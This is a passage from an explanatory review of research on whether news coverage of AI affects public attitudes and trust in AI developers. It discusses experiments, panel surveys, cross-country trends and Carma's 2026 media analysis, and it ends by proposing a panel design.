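Many effects probably fade quickly. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. With roughly 750 people per group, they would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but could easily have missed one half that size. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US presidential election and Germany's government collapsed, which may have made participants more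 likely to forget an invented speech about robots.

Most participants also read only one side, whereas people who follow the news see both praise and criticism. Bingaman and colleagues found that support was about the same among participants who received both messages as among those who received neither, as one would expect if the messages cancelled out. But opposing arguments don't always cancel out. In the three-country experiment, the balanced statement increased demand for political intervention by 4.0 points, more than half the increase from the pessimistic statement.

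### Why they may be larger

News coverage goes on for years, but an experiment with a single story can't show how its effects accumulate. Suppose one favourable story a week raises trust in a company by one point, and half of any gain fades before the next story. Trust is one point higher after the first story, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and the gain never exceeds two points. If only a tenth fades each week, the gain eventually approaches ten points. The experiment would find a one-point gain in both cases. The real gain would probably be smaller than ten points, because the fiftieth story about a helpful chatbot is unlikely to have as much effect as the first.

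The control group has also seen much news about AI before the experiment. If years of coverage have already convinced people that AI is powerful and unavoidable, the researchers will find that another article with the same message has a small effect because the earlier coverage had a large one. This problem has grown since Bingaman and colleagues ran their experiment in 2020, when far fewer people had an opinion about AI.

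Someone who never reads about OpenAI may still hear about it from a colleague who does, and a story that many outlets repeat can make a view seem normal. Survey experiments mostly miss these effects, because participants answer alone and usually don't know what the others have read.

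## Whether opinion follows coverage outside the laboratory

Years of news coverage might change opinion in ways that a single article in an experiment can't. To test this, researchers compare the news people normally read with what they think. They can survey people once, question the same people repeatedly, or compare trends in coverage and opinion. None of these methods assigns people at random to the news they see, so other explanations are harder to rule out. So far, there is fairly good evidence that news makes people aware of AI, but only weak evidence that it makes them like or trust it.

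### One-off surveys

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while about 12% used survey experiments. A typical survey, *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Lee and colleagues), covered 1,206 American adults and found that those who got more information about AI from the media supported AI more.

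If favourable coverage persuades people, those who read more of it should like AI more. But the same pattern could appear because people choose what they read, or because something else, such as a job in software, leads them both to read about AI and to like it. Researchers can adjust for age, education and politics, but not for factors they didn't measure.

*In AI We Trust* (2025) comes closer to the question of trust in AI developers, because it covers Americans' trust in the main groups responsible for managing AI. People who trusted these groups more also supported AI more. The link between people's media diets and their trust differed between liberals and conservatives, perhaps because they get different news or react differently to the same story.

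An average for the whole public could hide the effect of news. If coverage raised trust by five points among conservatives and lowered it by five among an equal number of liberals, the average wouldn't change. Similarly, overall confidence in AI companies stayed the same in Pew's surveys while Republicans' and Democrats' levels of confidence diverged.

### Questioning the same people again

A panel survey can show whether people's news habits predict how their opinions change later. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) followed up with the 1,936 Americans who had taken part in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment in March 2020. About six months later, 1,205 of them answered the questions again.

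In the second survey, people who followed technology news almost every day supported AI more than those who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points on the same scale from 0 to 4. This difference is adjusted for people's first answers and their backgrounds. Coverage at the time was fairly favourable. Of 114 stories about AI from those months, 55% presented it as social progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control. The result fits the idea that people move towards the view they encounter most often.

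But this method can show a change where none occurred. It predicts each person's second score from their first, and a difference of one point in the first survey predicted a difference of only 0.48 points in the second. The people who followed technology news most closely were already about 0.33 points more supportive in the first survey. If that gap had stayed the same, the method would have predicted a gap of only 0.16 points (0.33 × 0.48), and the other 0.17 would have appeared as an effect of the news. This rough calculation suggests that more than half of the 0.3 points could be a difference that already existed between the groups.

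The link between following technology news and support also depended on how often people watched science fiction. Among people who hardly ever watched it, support was about the same whether they followed technology news regularly (2.30) or not (2.33). Among regular viewers, support was 2.89 for those who followed technology news and 2.40 for those who didn't. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news reinforced friendly portrayals of AI in films and made the menacing ones seem less plausible. These combinations of habits explained very little of the variation in support, so the pattern may not hold up in another sample.

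The results are now mainly of historical interest. They predate ChatGPT, and in 2020 it was Republicans who were turning against AI.

Newer statistical methods can partly account for long-standing differences between people by comparing each person with their own usual level of trust or news use. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust* applied this approach to 1,294 people surveyed four times around the 2022 French election. One finding was that trusting a news outlet led people to use it more. Researchers studying AI news who ignored this effect could mistake people's preference for outlets they already trust for the influence of those outlets.

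*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, a Dutch paper by Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), is the best panel study of AI news so far. They combined surveys with 2,056 articles about ChatGPT published between January and October 2023. To estimate each person's exposure, they multiplied the number of articles in each outlet over the previous four weeks by the number of days a week the person used that outlet. They also used software to score the articles' tone.

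News exposure helped people find out about ChatGPT. Among people who hadn't heard of it, about 54% of those with high exposure had learned of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But neither positive nor negative coverage had a clear effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse. This fits agenda-setting theory, which concerns people's attention rather than their opinions.

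The failure to find an effect on opinion isn't conclusive. The researchers knew which outlets people usually read, but not which articles. The outlets' average tone also hardly changed over the ten months, so even a real effect would have been hard to detect. There seems to be no panel study from 2025 or 2026 that links people's reading to their trust in AI developers.

### Comparing trends and countries

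Coverage and opinion can also change together because both respond to the same event. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a separate sample of similar size in summer 2023. The share of respondents who found the use of AI in decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. The generative AI boom also tripled the share of Swiss news articles about AI. Baumann and colleagues think public debate probably influenced attitudes, but they didn't test this, and people may have been reacting to ChatGPT itself.

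German opinion later moved in the opposite direction. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Report 2025* (2025) found that attitudes to AI worsened between 2022 and 2023 but improved in 2024. The institute also found that the share of Germans with a positive view rose from 27% in 2023 to 37% in 2025. This recovery is hard to explain if more coverage by itself makes people warier, unless German outlets had started writing less about AI.

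Comparing countries has a similar problem. Both coverage and opinion tend to be more negative in North America than in much of Asia, but this doesn't show that the coverage shaped the opinion. Editors live in the same society as their readers and may write for people who are already worried. Countries also differ in wealth, government policy and how many people expect AI to improve their lives.

### Carma's opposite trends

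The most recent comparison of coverage and opinion comes from Carma, which sells media analysis to communications departments. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 and a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries. Public trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, while "trust signals" in the media fell from 35% to 26%. Positive coverage fell from 57% to 47%, and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%.

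If these figures are right, opinion did not simply follow coverage. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* (2026) reported the finding under the subheading "Trust is moving beyond the media". But the survey asked people which feeling about AI and its effects on society was strongest, with options including trust, excitement, fear and anger, rather than whether they trusted AI. Someone who was excited about AI in 2025 but had got used to it by 2026 might have switched to "trust" without thinking any better of it. Trust did overtake excitement as the most common answer in 2026.

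The trend in Carma's survey can differ from those in American polls partly because of how Carma asked the question, and partly because only 400 of the respondents were American, while many came from countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil. Sanchis also cites a Gallup study in which excitement about AI among young Americans fell from 36% to 22% in a year. Carma's survey was about AI, not the companies that make it.

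Sanchis offers two explanations for the rise in trust: messages about AI as a "trusted partner" are working, and people are learning from their own use of AI. Carma's clients would presumably prefer the first, but the data can't distinguish between them. Each trend was measured only twice, so many other changes between 2025 and 2026 could also have caused the rise.

### Why trust can stay low despite the publicity

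Few Americans trust AI developers, which is puzzling if industry communications shape coverage and coverage shapes opinion. Company voices still appear in the news. In Carma's 2026 sample, chief executives made up 30% of the main commentators on AI and other senior executives 25%, though not all of them worked for AI developers. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

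One possible explanation for people's fears is that coverage is no longer favourable. Carma's figures partly support this, although positive articles still outnumbered negative ones worldwide. In the North American newspapers that Piper and Pearman studied, negative articles already outnumbered positive ones by 2024. But harsher coverage can't fully explain the fears. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans in 2020 what first came to mind about AI, 13% mentioned dangers and 9% social progress, even though the news favoured progress. Concern in Pew's surveys has also barely changed since 2023.

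**Readers discount what companies say.** In Carma's survey, chief executives were among the least trusted sources on AI, although coverage featuring them was the most positive. Academics were the most trusted. 59% of respondents agreed that many companies exaggerate their use of AI, though this is about businesses in general. If distrustful readers discount favourable news, the link between media use and support for AI should be weakest among people who are hostile to it. Choi and colleagues found the reverse: the link was stronger among people who felt more anger and less hope about AI. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because it comes from a one-off survey and the information people got from the media may not have come from companies.

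Other influences, including people's own use of AI, fears about jobs, and social media, matter more than news coverage. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose while both their positive and negative attitudes weakened, so using AI more doesn't necessarily make people like it more. The sample was small, and the study didn't measure trust in the companies.

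Existing reputations may matter too. Biały and colleagues describe "trust transfer", in which people extend their trust in an institution to the AI it develops or uses. Distrust might spread the same way, for instance from Facebook to Meta's chatbot. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, surveyed 981 American adults and found that trust predicted opinions of AI better than media use did. But news could still influence those opinions by affecting trust.

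Job fears and social media are also hard to separate from news. In Carma's sample, 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI appeared in the context of layoffs, and 52% of those articles were negative. A worker's fear of losing their job may have come from an executive's announcement. People also get news through social media, and in surveys in Germany and Spain, Goyanes, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people who did so more often were more interested in AI. Interest in AI is different from trust, but the finding shows why treating news and social media as rivals can be misleading.

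Trust might be even lower without the publicity. Poll trends alone can't test this, because it could be true whatever they show. Brewer and colleagues' results allow a generous estimate for 2020. If technology news caused the whole 0.3-point difference, it raised support by 0.16 points for a person with average news habits. Without it, average support in the second survey would have been 2.50 instead of 2.66. This effect is small, and companies would have been responsible for only part of it because they didn't supply all the news. The effect on trust in today's AI developers could be larger or smaller.

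### Data that would separate the explanations

A better panel would question the same people several times a year about the competence, honesty and intentions of named companies. With participants' permission, software would record which articles and posts they opened, and researchers would code each one for tone and for reliance on company material. They would also need to record people's use of AI and any layoffs in their occupation. The explanations predict different results:

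| Explanation | What the panel should find |
|---|---|
| Coverage is less favourable | Trust falls most among readers of outlets that became more critical |
| Readers discount company claims | Favourable stories raise trust less when readers recognise a company as the source |
| Other influences matter more | Trust changes after people start using AI or see layoffs in their occupation, whatever news they read |
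| Trust would be lower without publicity | Trust falls among people who lose access to favourable coverage |

The last prediction is the hardest to test, because people who stop reading favourable stories may have done so after losing trust. Researchers would need a case in which people's news changed for reasons unrelated to their views. For example, a local newspaper might cancel its wire service to save money and stop running reports based on company announcements. Researchers could then compare changes in trust among its readers and among readers of similar newspapers that kept the service. The study would need many such newspapers, because most readers would still see news about AI elsewhere and the effect would probably be small.
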